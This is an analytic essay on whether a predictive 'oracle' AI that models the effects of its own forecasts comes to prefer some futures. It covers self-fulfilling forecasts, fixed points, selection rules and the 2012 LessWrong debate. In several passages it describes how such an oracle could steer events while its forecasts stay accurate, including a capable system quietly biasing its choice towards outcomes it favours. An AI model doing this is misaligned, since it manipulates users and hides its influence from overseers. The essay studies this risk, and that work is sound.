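# Whether a predictor that allows for the effects of its own forecasts comes to prefer some futures

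## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

A forecast can change the event it is about. If a respected analyst predicts that a bank will fail, depositors may withdraw their money and so cause the failure. If a road agency predicts a jam, enough drivers may stay at home to prevent it. A human forecaster can often ignore such effects, because few people act on any one forecast. An AI system that millions of people consult could not. A capable one might work out beforehand how its audience would react and discard every forecast that the reaction would falsify. Some people who write about AI safety hold that such a system already favours some futures over others, though its designers asked it only for accuracy. Others hold that aiming for accuracy means ranking futures only by how likely they are.

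### The exchange of May 2012

Both positions appear in a short exchange on LessWrong, a discussion site that hosted much of the early argument about risks from advanced AI. Holden Karnofsky (2012) had argued there, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, that software could be extremely capable without pursuing any goal. Some of his readers discussed whether this held for a machine that only predicts.

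One commenter asked how such a machine could predict its own output before it had finished producing it, and suggested that it could go through its possible reports until it found one that would come true once issued. Someone replying accepted that some search of this kind would work and compared the machine to a chess program, whose moves also affect later positions on the board. The machine might revise a forecast that would falsify itself, the replier argued, but this would not give it a utility function, because utility means a ranking of futures that goes beyond how likely they are.

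The reply to this focused on how the machine revises its report. Suppose the machine calculates that printing "X happens" would prevent X. It removes X from the report, even though X might have happened if it had printed nothing. Suppose it also calculates that printing "Y happens" would lead to Y, so it keeps Y in. "Here is a utility function born," the objector concluded: "it prefers Y to X." The defender replied that people can argue over words like "prefer" without defining them, or can tie them to an algorithm. The defender pointed to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent in which utility is a separate term that a designer can remove, leaving only probability.

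### Why it came up there

Karnofsky was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. His post of 11 May 2012 explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on giving future AI systems goals compatible with human ones. One of his objections was that the institute assumed a very intelligent machine would have goals. He offered Google Maps as a counterexample. The program considers many routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user may follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. The program gains nothing if the user follows the route, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

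Karnofsky distinguished between two sets of instructions, an "agent" and a "tool". Both first calculate, from a fixed body of data, which action would maximise some parameter. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a human reader, including the action's likely consequences and the alternatives. He thought that programmers could nearly always separate the calculating from the executing, as they do in most existing software, and that it was a category error to speak of a tool as "wanting" something.

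A predictor may change the world just by displaying its result, without deceiving anyone. If enough drivers follow the route Google Maps shows, the traffic on that route will no longer match the estimate used to choose it. A commenter on Karnofsky's post warned about this effect in oracles, the usual name for AI systems that only answer questions. The commenter argued that such a system has an implicit drive to issue the predictions most likely to be correct, and that a powerful enough one can model the effect of issuing each prediction. The commenter concluded that it will issue self-fulfilling prophecies with no regard for what people value.

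Would anyone build such a thing without meaning to? On this the thread divided. One commenter held that it takes a very specific architecture, a program that considers how each possible output would affect its own correctness and picks its output accordingly. The more likely design, on this view, maximises correctness without treating its own act of answering as one of the causes at work. The dangerous design would also be the more complicated one. It contains a powerful predictor as a component, and an engineer could simply have used the component. (The commenter called this last argument speculative.)

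Another commenter doubted that self-fulfilling forecasts need any special handling. A program's outputs are events that follow from ordinary facts about how people designed and installed it, and a general-purpose predictor would have a lot of data about them. It could therefore take its own behaviour into account by default, as it does everything else. It would not need to know its answer in advance, as long as its algorithm in effect estimated how accurate each candidate forecast would be if issued and then chose the most accurate one.

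Both were arguing from intuition about machines that nobody had built, and they came close to agreeing that only examining specific algorithms could settle the matter. The defender of the special architecture became less sure as the argument went on. A predictor that gathers evidence about its own past behaviour might find that it had issued self-fulfilling forecasts before, expect to do so again, and so never stop. The two also agreed that a machine that prints a single number seemed unlikely to do much harm, but they were more worried about one that prints a great many.

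### Forecasts that act on their own subject

In 2012, people used the word "oracle" in different ways. Karnofsky had seen it applied both to a hostile AI that its makers keep in a box and to an AI with a carefully designed utility function that leaves it "wishing" to answer helpfully. A commenter objected that only the second use was established. Either way, the definition includes a utility function, which would assume an answer to the dispute. Defined neutrally, by its output alone, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions or issues forecasts and takes no other action, whatever goes on inside it. The dispute concerns the kind that LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* describes as a "predictor", which takes in a body of data and returns a probability distribution over possible future data. The entry lists the predictions' influence on people among the dangers that writers have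 proposed.

The response function f describes how an audience's reaction to a forecast affects the forecasted event. If the announced probability of the event is p, then f(p) is the chance of the event after people hear that forecast. The no-report baseline is the chance of the event if no forecast is announced. It may differ from f(0), because announcing a probability of zero is also a forecast, and people may act on it.

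In the jam example, with invented numbers, a certain bridge has a 70% chance of a jam on Friday evening if the road agency announces no forecast. When the agency announces a probability p, some drivers change their plans, and the chance of a jam becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the agency announces 70%, the chance drops to 38% and the forecast is wrong. The warning is self-defeating because people make it false by heeding it. If the agency then corrects its forecast to 38%, some drivers come back and the chance rises to about 57%. The forecast is accurate only if the agency announces 50%, because the chance of a jam is then 0.8 − 0.3, which is also 50%.

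A forecast that is still correct after its announcement is self-consistent. Such a forecast p satisfies p = f(p), where f is the response function, and mathematicians call it a fixed point of f. A response function can have one fixed point, several or, if it jumps, none.

The bank example has two fixed points. Suppose depositors stay calm if the announced probability of failure is below 30%, and the bank then fails with probability 2%. If the announced probability is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 95%. An analyst who announces 2% is correct, and so is one who announces 95%, even though the bank would almost certainly have survived without any announcement. The 95% forecast is self-fulfilling in the everyday sense, because it creates the conditions that make it true. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later essay, uses "self-fulfilling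 prophecy" and "fixed point" as names for the same thing, and its example is a highly trusted oracle asked to predict the stock market. This technical usage is a little wider than the everyday one, since the agency's 50% is also a fixed point but few people would call it a prophecy.

A good record therefore doesn't necessarily show that a forecaster is good at prediction. In a comment on *Practical tools and agents*, a follow-up to Karnofsky's post, one reader remarked that an oracle does not have to be a good predictor to be right. The analyst who said 95% was right, but the forecast's accuracy would not help depositors who lost their savings.

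### Scores, utilities and preferences

To get accurate forecasts out of a person or a program, one usually grades them. The grading has to be such that honesty pays, and a proper scoring rule is a way of grading under which, if the forecast does not affect the event, reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score. A standard example charges a penalty equal to the squared distance between the forecast and what happened, where the event counts as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is q and reports p expects to pay

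q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

On the right-hand side, q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, which the forecaster cannot change. The other term, (p − q)², is smallest when p = q, so forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 70% and says so expects a penalty of 0.21; saying 90% raises it to 0.25.

All of this assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. If people react to the announcement, f(p) replaces the fixed belief q, so the choice of p changes both terms at once. Honesty is then no longer guaranteed to give the best expected score. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* argues that an oracle evaluated on its accuracy has an incentive to use its answers to make the world more predictable, and that attempts to do so can be dangerous even if they never reach a fixed point.

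The 2012 exchange depended on the term "utility function", which means something different from a score on forecasts. Alignment Forum's *Utility Functions* defines it as an assignment of numbers to outcomes such that the agent always prefers outcomes with higher numbers to those with lower numbers. For each option, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the largest sum. An outcome's probability can therefore change without changing its utility, and vice versa.

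In the bank example, an oracle that may announce only self-consistent forecasts must give either a 2% or a 95% chance of failure. If its utility is 1 for the bank's survival and 0 for its failure, announcing 2% has an expected utility of 0.98 and announcing 95% has one of 0.05, so it announces 2%. If the two utilities are swapped, it announces 95%. Both forecasts are correct once announced, so nobody could tell from their accuracy that the two versions of the oracle rank the outcomes in opposite ways. A program with no utilities would also announce 2% if it tried the candidate forecasts in ascending order and stopped at the first self-consistent one, so on this one question it would behave exactly like the oracle that values the bank's survival.

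A definition of preference therefore has to consider more than a single announcement. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* starts with a relation between pairs of outcomes. An agent weakly prefers one outcome to another if it finds the first at least as desirable. It is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other, and its preference is strict if the weak preference holds in only one direction. If an agent prefers no outcome to any other, then in the textbook's words "it does not matter what the agent does". The relation does not provide a way to tell, from the outside, whether a given machine finds anything desirable.

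As a working definition, a predictor's preference over futures is a ranking of possible outcomes that guides what the predictor does and is not just an estimate of how likely they are. The second condition is needed because every forecaster ranks outcomes by likelihood. One who gives rain 80% and sunshine 20% ranks rain above sunshine without favouring it. The ranking must also guide what the predictor does, because an observer can read a ranking into any program's behaviour afterwards. Karnofsky noted that one could fit a utility function to Google Maps's actions, "as to any set of actions", though no single quantity drives its operations. If such a ranking were enough, every program would have preferences and there would be nothing to dispute. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much more the word "preference" should require.

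The question of whether a particular predictor prefers some futures can be divided into smaller ones. Which forecasts about the event would stay true once announced, and if there are several, what determines which one the predictor gives? Does rejecting the others amount to ranking futures, as the objector of 2012 claimed? What test would distinguish a preference from an estimate of likelihood? Does the system choose its forecast for the score it expects after the forecast has had its effect, and did its training reward it for influence, intentionally or not? If the choice of forecast does steer events, how could a designer remove that choice from the predictor, and how much less useful would that make it?

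## Find the forecasts that stay true once announced, and what picks among them

To tell what a predictor favours, we need to know which forecasts would have stayed true once announced. The road agency had only one, so we can't infer a preference from its announcement. The bank analyst had two, and the choice between them could reflect a preference. The number of such forecasts depends on how the audience responds, so the first step is to work out the response function.

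### Writing down the response function

Each response function f is specific to one event and one audience. If we plot the resulting probability f(p) against the announced probability p, the self-consistent forecasts are the points where the curve meets the diagonal f(p) = p.

Estimating f from past records can give the wrong answer. Suppose an oracle rates startups, and nearly all of those it gave a 10% chance went on to fail. Some failed because investors read the forecast, but many were weak to begin with, and f(0.1) should include only what the announcement does to the startup being rated. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes the same point about a predictor that models its own reports as effects of earlier causes, such as its parameters. Such a predictor should treat a candidate report as an intervention, as if someone had set it from outside,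 and not as evidence about the case.

Hardly anyone knows f exactly, so modellers start from simple shapes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) describes two. In the first, called drift, the chance of the event moves part of the way from the no-report baseline b towards the forecast:

f(p) = αp + (1 − α)b.

The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures the strength of the pull. The paper's example of a strong pull is inflation, because people who expect prices to rise will raise their own. Setting p = f(p) gives (1 − α)p = (1 − α)b. However strong the pull, if α is less than 1, the only forecast that stays true is p = b, which matches what would have happened anyway. If α is exactly 1, every forecast is self-consistent.

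The second shape, called reversion, covers forecasts that make a result less certain. A candidate's supporters may stay at home if they hear that she is almost sure to win. Here f(p) = 0.5w + b(1 − w), where b is her chance without any forecast and the weight w = 4(p − 0.5)² is 0 for a forecast of 50% and 1 for a forecast of 0% or 100%. If b is 90%, announcing 90% cuts her chance to about 64%. The quadratic equation p = f(p) has one solution between 0 and 1, at about 78%, so that forecast is correct once announced, although her chance was 90% before.

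### When a self-consistent forecast must exist

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with the tools of economics and statistics alone, because a forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. A formal reply came a generation later, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of machine learning research on such effects. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied prices. In the same year, Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three showed that a public prediction can change events and still come true if f is continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the forecast never makes the result jump.

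For a single probability, the proof is short. Let d(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the result exceeds the forecast. The result cannot be below 0 or above 1, so d(0) is zero or more and d(1) is zero or less. If d is continuous, it must therefore equal zero at some p between 0 and 1 inclusive, and at that point p = f(p). Hardt and Mendler-Dünner illustrate this with a pencil and a square. Any line drawn from the left edge to the right edge without leaving the square or lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

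Many forecasts consist of several numbers, such as the chances of three candidates, so the 1954 papers used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Under this theorem, if a continuous rule sends each point of a closed, bounded region without holes or dents to a point of the same region, at least one point stays where it was. The possible ways of dividing 100% among three candidates form such a region, so at least one division stays true after it is announced.

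The theorem requires that the oracle can announce any number from 0 to 1. Suppose that f(p) = 1 − p for some audience. A forecast of 50% is then correct, because p = 1 − p when p = 0.5. An oracle that may answer only "yes" (1) or "no" (0) has no correct answer, because f(1) = 0 and f(0) = 1, so each answer brings about the opposite outcome. The 50% forecast favors neither outcome, so people learn very little from it about which to expect.

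If the response function is not continuous, there may be no self-consistent forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a man called Bob who acts against any prediction he sees. If the forecast gives less than a 50% chance that he will do something, he does it, and otherwise he refuses. His response function therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at 0.5 without meeting the diagonal, so no forecast shown to Bob is self-consistent. The machine in the story is 99% accurate about Bob as long as he does not see its predictions, so it does not fail because it knows too little about him.

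Real audiences are made up of individuals, so their response functions may have steps too. Small steps hardly matter, because some forecast will be wrong by no more than about the height of a step. The response of a million voters can be nearly continuous even if each one switches as abruptly as Bob, provided they don't all switch at the same forecast.

### Finding the forecast

Forecasters might never discover the correct forecast, even with a proof that one exists. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that to find it, forecasters in Grunberg and Modigliani's model would have to know the whole of f, including how far the public believes them. If the public believes them less than they think, f is a different function with a different solution.

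*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a method that works without knowing f in advance or assuming that f is continuous. In each of many cases, the forecaster announces a prediction, observes what happens and adjusts its prediction rule. The adjustments come from a kind of learning algorithm whose guarantees hold even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. After n cases, the forecaster keeps all n rules and picks one at random for each new case. The average mismatch between forecasts and outcomes then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

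This is possible even though Bob has no self-consistent forecast, because Perdomo's standard is weaker than p = f(p). Suppose a machine announces 49% to Bob on half of all days and 51% on the other half. He acts whenever it announces 49% and refuses whenever it announces 51%. The average forecast is 50% and Bob acts half the time, so anyone who does not distinguish sharply between 49% and 51% will find nothing wrong with the record, even though each single forecast was far off. The method also needs many similar cases to learn from, which a forecaster of one election or one war does not have.

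Perdomo warns that a predictor can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the variation among outcomes. For example, if the audience has f(p) = 1 − p, a predictor that always announces 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the outcomes are coin tosses.

### None, one or several

The direction in which people react affects how many self-consistent forecasts there are. If a higher forecast always lowers the chance of the event, as with the traffic jam, the curve of f slopes down while the diagonal slopes up, so they can meet at most once. If a higher forecast raises the chance, they may meet several times. A rising f always has at least one self-consistent forecast, even if it jumps. The bank example has two, despite the sudden panic at 30%. f has none only if it drops abruptly across the diagonal, as Bob's does.

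Palacio-Vera's model has two types of people that fit this division. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, and "trackers" go along with it. He gives traffic jams as an example of a situation full of hermits, and bank runs as an example of one full of trackers. He finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct by creating the regularity it describes, even where a correct private forecast, which nobody hears, is impossible.

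Economists have disagreed about how often the first case occurs, in which no correct forecast exists. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that most self-defeating public predictions have, in principle, at least one correct alternative. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. For the dispute about preferences, though, the troublesome case is the one with more than one correct forecast.

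### A startup with three true forecasts

Heitzig, who works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives an example that can be solved in full. A founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer as well, and it will affect how much money they provide and how hard everyone works. If nobody announces anything, the chance of success is 0.4. If the oracle announces p, it becomes

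f(p) = p + (p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9)(αp + β), with α = −25/12 and β = −25/36.

Heitzig built the formula to have known solutions. The part added to p is zero when p is 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9, so at those values f(p) = p. The last bracket is negative for every probability, so it adds no further solution. It also keeps f rising from 0.05 to 0.95 as p goes from 0 to 1. The startup does better than forecast when p is below 0.1 or between 0.8 and 0.9, and worse when p is between 0.1 and 0.8 or above 0.9.

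So the oracle can truthfully announce a 10%, 80% or 90% chance of success, but not the 40% baseline. Announcing 40% lowers the chance to about 31%, because it discourages people who would have carried on without a forecast.

Suppose the oracle corrects each forecast by replacing it with the result it would produce. Starting from 0.40, the forecast falls to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17 and 0.14, and continues towards 0.1. Starting from 0.85, it rises slowly to 0.855, 0.859 and 0.864, and after eleven revisions it has passed 0.89 on its way to 0.9. The oracle may do all this in its own calculations and announce only the last number.

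The slope of f at each solution explains these paths. Near a solution, each revision multiplies the remaining error by approximately the slope. At 0.1 the slope is about 0.49, so each revision roughly halves the error, and at 0.9 it is about 0.79, so the error shrinks by about a fifth. Both forecasts are stable. At 0.8 the slope is about 1.17, so the error grows, which makes 0.8 a threshold. The forecast and the founder's actual chance both end at 0.1 if the oracle starts at 0.79, and at 0.9 if it starts at 0.81.

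Repeated revision doesn't always lead to a stable forecast. In the jam example the slope is −0.6, so the agency overshoots by less each time and its forecasts converge on 50%. With f(p) = 1 − p the slope is −1, and a forecaster who starts at 70% alternates between 70% and 30% forever. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a general theorem for machine learning. If the data respond weakly enough to the model, and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved, retraining on the latest data leads to a single stable model from any starting point. In the startup example people respond too strongly for that, so the starting point matters.

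### What settles the choice

A selection rule is whatever determines which forecast the oracle issues when several are self-consistent, even if nobody wrote it down. The table shows the results of some possible rules in the founder's case. Because each forecast is self-consistent, the number announced is also her chance of success.

| Selection rule | Forecast announced |
|---|---|
| Revise repeatedly, starting from the baseline of 0.4 | 0.1 |
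| Revise repeatedly, starting from 0.85 | 0.9 |
| Try numbers in ascending order, stop at the first that works | 0.1 |
| Try numbers in descending order | 0.9 |
| Start at 0.5 and work outwards | 0.8 |
| Pick one of the three at random | 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 |
| Take the one closest to the baseline | 0.1 |
| Take the one with the best chance of success | 0.9 |

Some of these rules could arise without anyone planning them. John Maxwell's *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* (2019) describes a hypothetical predictor whose model of the world includes a predictor like itself. To forecast what people will do, it simulates the other machine's forecast, which depends on a further simulation, and so on. The chain has to stop somewhere, perhaps at a simulated machine that has crashed and gives no forecast. Each layer outwards then amounts to one revision, starting from a world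 with no forecast. In the founder's case, such a machine's forecast would move towards 0.1, even though nobody had asked it to look for a self-consistent forecast.

The order of search is just as easy to overlook. A programmer who writes a loop from 0 to 100 is probably thinking about speed, not about how the order affects founders. Searching outwards from 0.5 leads to 0.8, which repeated revision would never find unless it started exactly there. An 80% forecast is also fragile. If the audience takes "80%" to mean a little less, the result will fall below even what they understood, and any later update will lower the forecast further.

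Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) considers choosing among valid forecasts at random. No post in LessWrong's index on the subject, *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, has more points. In the story, a company is building a machine that will predict everything for everyone. An intern objects that the machine cannot be a passive observer, because stocks will rise if it predicts a rise and fall if it predicts a fall. The intern argues that several predictions would be valid, each leading to a different future, and the machine will have to select one somehow. The head of the company suggests picking at random, which may seem to keep the machine from favoring any of those futures. The intern is appalled, because the fate of companies and even nations may one day depend on the machine's predictions, and nobody should leave that to chance. The intern wants the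 machine to learn human values and select the prediction that leads to the best future.

The head of the company won't have this either. If the public found out that the machine's makers had built in a value function that selected the future, they would regard it as a manipulator, however honest its answers and however kind its values. So the company's head decides that the machine will give whichever answer has the smallest expected error. Exact ties will not occur, and if they do, the machine can choose alphabetically. (In the startup example they do occur, since under the squared penalty 0.1 and 0.9 have the same expected error.)

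The intern objects that the stakes are too high for a random choice. A second problem is that choosing randomly changes the founder's chance of success. If the oracle gives each of the three forecasts an equal chance, her overall chance is 0.6, compared with 0.4 if it had kept quiet. If it leaves out the fragile 0.8, her chance is 0.5. Somebody has to decide which forecasts to include in the draw and how to weight them, and that decision affects how likely she is to succeed.

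King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, recount an experiment that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. The researchers picked about a fifth of an elementary school's pupils at random and told their teachers that a test had identified these children as likely to show unusual intellectual growth. Eight months later, the chosen children had gained significantly more in IQ than the rest, though later reviewers cautioned against overstating the size of such effects. Because the selection was random, the forecasts contained no information about the children when the researchers made them, and chance alone decided which children they helped.

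The remaining option is to give the oracle an explicit criterion. It could pick the forecast with the best chance of success or, as Heitzig reports from a research programme on non-agentic AI, the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm. Picking the stable forecast closest to the baseline can conflict with how people react, though it sounds more modest. With a baseline of 0.6, the nearest stable forecast is 0.9, but repeated revision from 0.6 leads down to 0.1. Heitzig rejects a related proposal partly for this reason. The choice switches at the midpoint between the two stable forecasts, although people's behaviour doesn't change there. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities so that it need not pick one.

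Demski qualified the intern's argument two days after publishing the story, writing that he did not confidently stand behind any of his characters. Some algorithms do search for self-consistent forecasts and choose among them. His example was logical induction, a theoretical method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which uses an exhaustive search that takes a great deal of computation. He thought most learning algorithms don't do this. They may go in circles or wander without reaching a self-consistent forecast, much as some fashions die out because they have become popular, while the business necktie lasted for decades. The intern's conclusion that the machine must decide somehow therefore holds for a predictor with a working consistency filter. For other designs, it depends on what the algorithm does.

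### How far a true forecast can lie from the baseline

In the founder's case, every self-consistent forecast is at least 30 points from what would have happened without one. Stuart Armstrong devised an example where that gap is as large as possible, even though the audience barely reacts. A rich donor is willing to give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the amount. The donor then tears up the cheque and writes one for £1 less than the charity predicted. The only accurate prediction is zero, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to the maximum, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

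A change of £1 moves the self-consistent forecast by £1 million. Making it a penny would not help, and neither would changing the amount on the original cheque, because that amount doesn't affect which predictions are accurate. Accepting slightly inaccurate predictions doesn't help either. If an error of £1 is acceptable, every figure from zero to £2 million will do, and the charity must again choose among them.

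The slope explains this too. If the charity raises its prediction by £1, the donor raises the gift by £1, so the slope is exactly 1 and nothing holds the prediction near the original cheque. Now let k be the largest slope of f in either direction, and suppose that k is less than 1. A self-consistent forecast p then satisfies

|p − b| ≤ |f(b) − b| / (1 − k),

where b is the baseline. In words, the distance is at most the effect of announcing the baseline, divided by 1 − k. If announcing the baseline shifts the event by one percentage point and k is 0.5, the self-consistent forecast lies within two points of the baseline. If k is 0.9 it may be ten points away, and as k approaches 1 the limit disappears.

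Armstrong did not think donors actually behave like this. Large gifts usually follow a longer process involving several people, and he expected that in practice most self-confirming predictions would be fairly close to what would have happened anyway. Elections and other contests that a forecast can tip tend to be close already. He made an exception for forecasts that give people new ideas. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks a very capable AI for next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner may conclude that the AI has foreseen some disaster, and close the company. If the answer is £10 million, the owner may cancel every project except the one gamble that could earn that much, and the money this frees may make the gamble pay off. Both forecasts could come true, though both are far from £100,000. Armstrong noted that a predictor would have to find such remote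 forecasts before it could issue them, and a simple one that extrapolates from past sequences probably could not.

### Steering an outcome without preferring it

An oracle that always revises from the baseline will tell the founder she has a 10% chance, and this will lower her chance from 40% to 10%. This is steering in the ordinary sense, because the announcement determines which of several possible futures comes about. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the word more narrowly, to mean moving people towards behaviour on which the model makes smaller errors. They contrast this with learning, which fits a model to people as they are. The founder's oracle need not make smaller errors than it would have with another forecast, but it affects her just as much.

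Nothing so far shows that the oracle favours failure. A misprint that put "10%" in the report would have harmed her equally, and it would not have shown that the printer wanted her to fail. If she asks instead for the chance that her startup will fail, the self-consistent answers are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. A program that tries numbers in ascending order now stops at a 10% chance of failure, which means a 90% chance of success. When she asked about success, the same program stopped at a 10% chance of success. It is biased towards small numbers, and which future this produces depends on how she words the question.

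The oracle that revises from the baseline is harder to dismiss because it leads to a 90% chance of failure under either wording. Its program never compares success with failure, though an observer who watched it advise a hundred founders in the same position might well suspect it of malice. The direction of its revisions depends on where a founder starts and how her investors react, so the same program would announce 0.9 to a founder whose baseline was 0.85. The rule that picks the best chance of success does compare the two outcomes, so it meets the working definition of a preference over futures.

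As with the bank, we cannot tell from the forecast's accuracy which kind of oracle the founder consulted. King and Mertens observe that a self-fulfilling prediction produces no error signal, because it comes true and so hides any mistake behind it. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to exploit this. If its designers have not fixed the selection rule, the system could bias the choice towards outcomes it favours, and every forecast would still come true.

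## Does discarding inconsistent forecasts rank futures?

The founder's oracle had three forecasts to choose from, so its choice could have introduced a preference for success or failure. The objector of 2012 went further, claiming that the preference arises earlier, when the machine discards forecasts that would prove false. If so, even a machine left with only one usable forecast would already prefer one future to another.

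### The argument, premise by premise

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs as follows.

1. Before it reports anything, the machine works out what each possible report would cause.
2. It discards "X happens" if announcing X would prevent X, and keeps "Y happens" if announcing Y would lead to Y.
3. X might have happened if the machine had reported nothing.
4. By discarding one report and keeping the other, the machine makes Y happen instead of X.
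5. A machine that makes Y happen instead of X prefers Y to X.

Premise 1 describes a kind of machine, and the defender did not dispute it. Premise 2 defines a consistency filter for plain statements, not probabilities. Announcements rarely prevent anything with certainty, so such a filter needs a threshold. Here, it keeps a report if the report has at least an even chance of coming true after the machine announces it. Premise 3 concerns the no-report baseline. The conclusion would follow without this premise, but the premise makes it tempting because the machine then seems to have taken something away from X. The disagreement is about premises 4 and 5.

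Suppose that exactly one of X and Y will happen, and that X has a chance of 0.7 and Y a chance of 0.3 if the machine reports nothing. If it announces X, people react and X's chance falls to 0.1. If it announces Y, Y's chance rises to 0.9. The filter discards "X happens", which would be wrong nine times in ten, and the machine reports Y, although X was more than twice as likely without a report. Premise 4 looks right, since the report triples Y's chance.

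However, announcing X and announcing Y lead to the same future. Exactly one of the events will happen, so if announcing X gives X a chance of 0.1, it gives Y a chance of 0.9, just as announcing Y does. Discarding "X happens" in favour of "Y happens" therefore changed whether the report would come true but had no effect on which event would occur. Y's chance rose from 0.3 to 0.9 because the machine made a report at all. A machine that aimed only to bring about Y would have no reason to pick one report over the other, and a machine that aimed to bring about X would have stayed silent.

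How much the choice of report affects the outcome depends on two probabilities. Let a be the chance of X after the machine announces X, and b the chance of Y after it announces Y. Switching the report from X to Y moves the chance of Y from 1 − a to b, a change of a + b − 1. In the example, this change is zero. If both reports are strongly self-fulfilling, with a = b = 0.9, the switch raises the chance of Y from 0.1 to 0.9, so the report largely determines the outcome. But both reports then pass the filter, so something else has to choose between them. Premise 4 can be partly true in intermediate cases. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.9, only "Y happens" passes, and Y is 30 percentage points more likely than it would have been after the other report.

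Premise 5 fares worse. Keep the program and the baseline as they were, and swap the audience's reactions.

| | Original audience | Swapped audience |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of X if the machine is silent | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Chance of X if it announces X | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Chance of Y if it announces Y | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Report that passes the filter | "Y happens" | "X happens" |

If reporting Y to the original audience showed that the predictor preferred Y, then reporting X to the swapped audience would show that it preferred X. The same code would then have opposite preferences about the same two events, depending on its audience. A simpler explanation is that the report depends on how people react and the predictor prefers neither event.

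The objector can reasonably reply that people's preferences about means also change with circumstances. A traveller takes the train when it snows and drives when it doesn't, but she always wants to arrive. Perhaps the machine also has a constant aim, which it serves by reporting Y to one audience and X to the other. This would be hard to rule out in advance, but accepting it means giving up the original conclusion that the machine prefers Y. We would also need to say what the constant aim is.

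### Three meanings of "likely"

The defender said that a utility function must rank futures by more than their likelihood. Whether the filter does this depends on which likelihood we compare it with.

One candidate is how likely each outcome would be if the machine made no forecast. X then has a probability of 0.7 and Y has 0.3, yet the machine reports Y. It therefore does not follow likelihood in this sense, and the objector was right that something else has overridden it.

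Another is the likelihood that a report comes true if the machine announces it. Here "Y happens" has 0.9 and "X happens" has 0.1, so the machine follows likelihood exactly. But the first figure applies when people have read "Y happens", and the second when they have read "X happens". They add up to 1 only because both reports happen to lead to the same future. Two strongly self-fulfilling reports would each get 0.9, but no single set of beliefs can give two incompatible events a 90% chance each. The figures therefore rank reports by how reliably they come true, rather than ranking futures.

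We could also calculate Y's average probability before the machine's output is known, weighting each possible output by the chance that the machine produces it. In the example, either report gives Y a probability of 0.9 and silence gives it 0.3, so if the machine stays silent with probability s, the average is 0.9 − 0.6s. That is 0.6 if the machine answers half of all such questions, but only 0.45 if it answers a quarter of them, in which case X is still more likely.

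The average depends on the predictor's own past reports. Suppose that each of the two possible reports gives the event it announces a 0.9 chance, and that the predictor has announced X in eight out of ten similar cases. The average chance of X is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A predictor that reports whichever event is likelier on average will announce X, and if it keeps doing so, the average chance of X rises toward 0.9. Its data would then show X as the normal outcome, even if it originally announced X more often only by accident.

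The claim that the filter "only tracks likelihood" is false if likelihood means the chance of an outcome when the machine reports nothing, and true if it means the chance once the forecast is announced. The two people arguing in 2012 seem to have used different senses. The objector pointed out that X might happen if the machine reported nothing, while the defender spoke of predictive accuracy, which depends on what happens after the announcement. Heitzig gives a reason to care about the second sense. Someone who asks an oracle a question knows that she will read the answer, so an estimate that assumes she never reads it doesn't apply to her situation.

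### AIXI without its utility term

The defender's other argument was that AIXI without its utility term is an oracle. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, traces the model to a series of papers and his book of 2005. Agents of this type choose actions by comparing expected utility, as *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) puts it. A LessWrong post, *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, gives the formula for a version with a finite lifetime. In slightly different letters, the action at step k is

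aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ [r(oₖ) + … + r(oₘ)] · ξ(oₖ … oₘ | h, aₖ … aₘ).

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The term ξ is the probability the agent assigns to a series of observations o, given its history h and its actions a. The square bracket is the sum of the rewards r in those observations, from the present step k to the last step m. Multiplying the two weights each possible future's reward by its probability. Each Σ adds up the results over the possible observations at one step, and each max selects the best action at a later step, since the agent can then respond to what it has seen. The "arg max" returns the present action with the largest total.

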